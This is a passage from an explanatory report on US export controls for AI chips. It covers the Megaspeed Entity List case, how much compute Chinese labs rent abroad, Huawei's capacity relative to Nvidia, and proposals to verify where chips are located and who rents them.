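US authorities could arrest Liaw, and each defendant faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted. But a conviction would not bring back any servers that are in China, where selling controlled American chips is not a crime. Controlling supply worked faster than the criminal case, since BIS had stopped shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the indictment became public.

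### Megaspeed in Singapore

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was one of Nvidia's largest chip customers. According to press reports quoted by Epoch, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, including at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips.

Much of the suspicion is based on the difference of 50,000 chips. This difference does not establish that the chips went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did. Megaspeed says it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

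AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026) summarizes news coverage of the case. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and in June US and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed together and interviewed its chief executive. On November 23, 2026, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List.

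BIS listed Megaspeed because of a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred. BIS needs less evidence to list a company than prosecutors need to convict one, so it can act earlier, but a listing is not a finding of guilt. Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026) reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and Singapore is investigating under its own laws.

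The United States could obtain Nvidia's records because Nvidia is American, and it could enter Megaspeed's premises because Singapore cooperated. It can now block new supplies, since the listed companies need a license for anything subject to the EAR and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. But it cannot seize the chips those companies already have abroad without a host state's help, and Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of hardware before BIS listed it.

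### What overseas computing is worth to Chinese labs

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Chips rented abroad and Chinese-made chips together account for most of that total. Epoch's figures imply that about 1.9 million are physically in China. The difference, roughly 900,000, is a rough indication of how much Chinese companies rent abroad, but the two groups used different methods and either total could be far off.

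Press reports give some idea of who rents computing power abroad. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, one of the companies BIS listed with Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* that Moonshot, the Beijing lab behind the Kimi models, rents its training computers and prefers overseas providers.

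Moonshot expects its usual six-month gap between major releases to grow to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but the same report says the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

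These are forecasts, made within days of the remote access rule taking effect. Moonshot's forecast applies to a complete loss of access, but the rule still allows rentals below the threshold and lets operators apply for licenses. Z.AI's model was late partly because American labs have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Z.AI has since released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three times the size, so labs can make up for some of the lost computing power with better methods.

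The chip rental market also responded. The Business Times reported that data centers in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. The drop is consistent with operators expecting less Chinese demand, though it could have other causes.

If the rule does slow Chinese labs, it will do so by binding companies that smuggling laws don't affect. These companies include data center operators, and one with a known address and a bank loan has much more to lose than a broker.

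### Do the controls send buyers to Huawei?

Critics of broad controls argue that they become less effective over time because they give foreign buyers a reason to avoid American technology and Chinese manufacturers a protected market at home. BIS has accepted a version of this argument, saying in its annual report that the AI Diffusion Rule would have "alienated American partners and allies".

So far, buyers have had little to switch to. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. A Malaysian operator that gave up Nvidia would compete with Huawei's customers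 in China for a very small supply.

Epoch also expects the gap to widen. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. US controls also cover memory and chipmaking equipment. If South Korean memory or Dutch and Japanese machines reached Chinese factories more freely, Huawei could make more chips, and threats to cut off American supplies would lose some of their force. The reach of the chip controls therefore depends on allies that object to some of Washington's methods.

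For 2026, the evidence favors the reply to the critics. It is much less informative about the 2030s, because factories and design teams take years to build and the controls have given China a strong reason to build both. Critics can also argue that a count of chips does not measure how well host governments cooperate. A government that resents the rules may comply with them but do little to look for violations.

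### Checking where chips are and who uses them

Two proposals would give BIS information that occasional visits cannot. The first is location verification, in which a chip shows roughly where it is by returning a signed answer to a coded message from a trusted server at a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, round trip, must be within about 1,000 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. Someone would still have to visit if the answer was slow, since ordinary network delays can cause that, or if the chip was switched off and gave no answer.

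The second proposal is customer identification, which requires a cloud company to establish who is renting its chips, much as a bank must identify its account holders. The two checks would catch different things:

| Situation | Location check | Customer check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves a server from Malaysia to China | Would reveal it | Would probably miss it |
| A Chinese lab rents 800 H100s in Malaysia under its own name | Would miss it | Would reveal it |
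| A Chinese lab rents the same chips through another company | Would miss it | Would reveal it only if the operator traced the ownership |

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported AI chips. Like the MATCH Act, it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends. In July 2026, C4ADS recommended that chip producers verify that their products reach only authorized buyers. An opinion article in CyberScoop calls for moving enforcement "from the airport gate to the factory floor".

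Regulation has taken customer identification further. In January 2024, BIS proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. That proposal would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own chips, but the due diligence duty in the remote access rule does, because the rule applies to the chips wherever they are. However, the rule does not give BIS a complete list of each operator's customers, so BIS may not find out about poor due diligence until an officer visits or a competitor complains.
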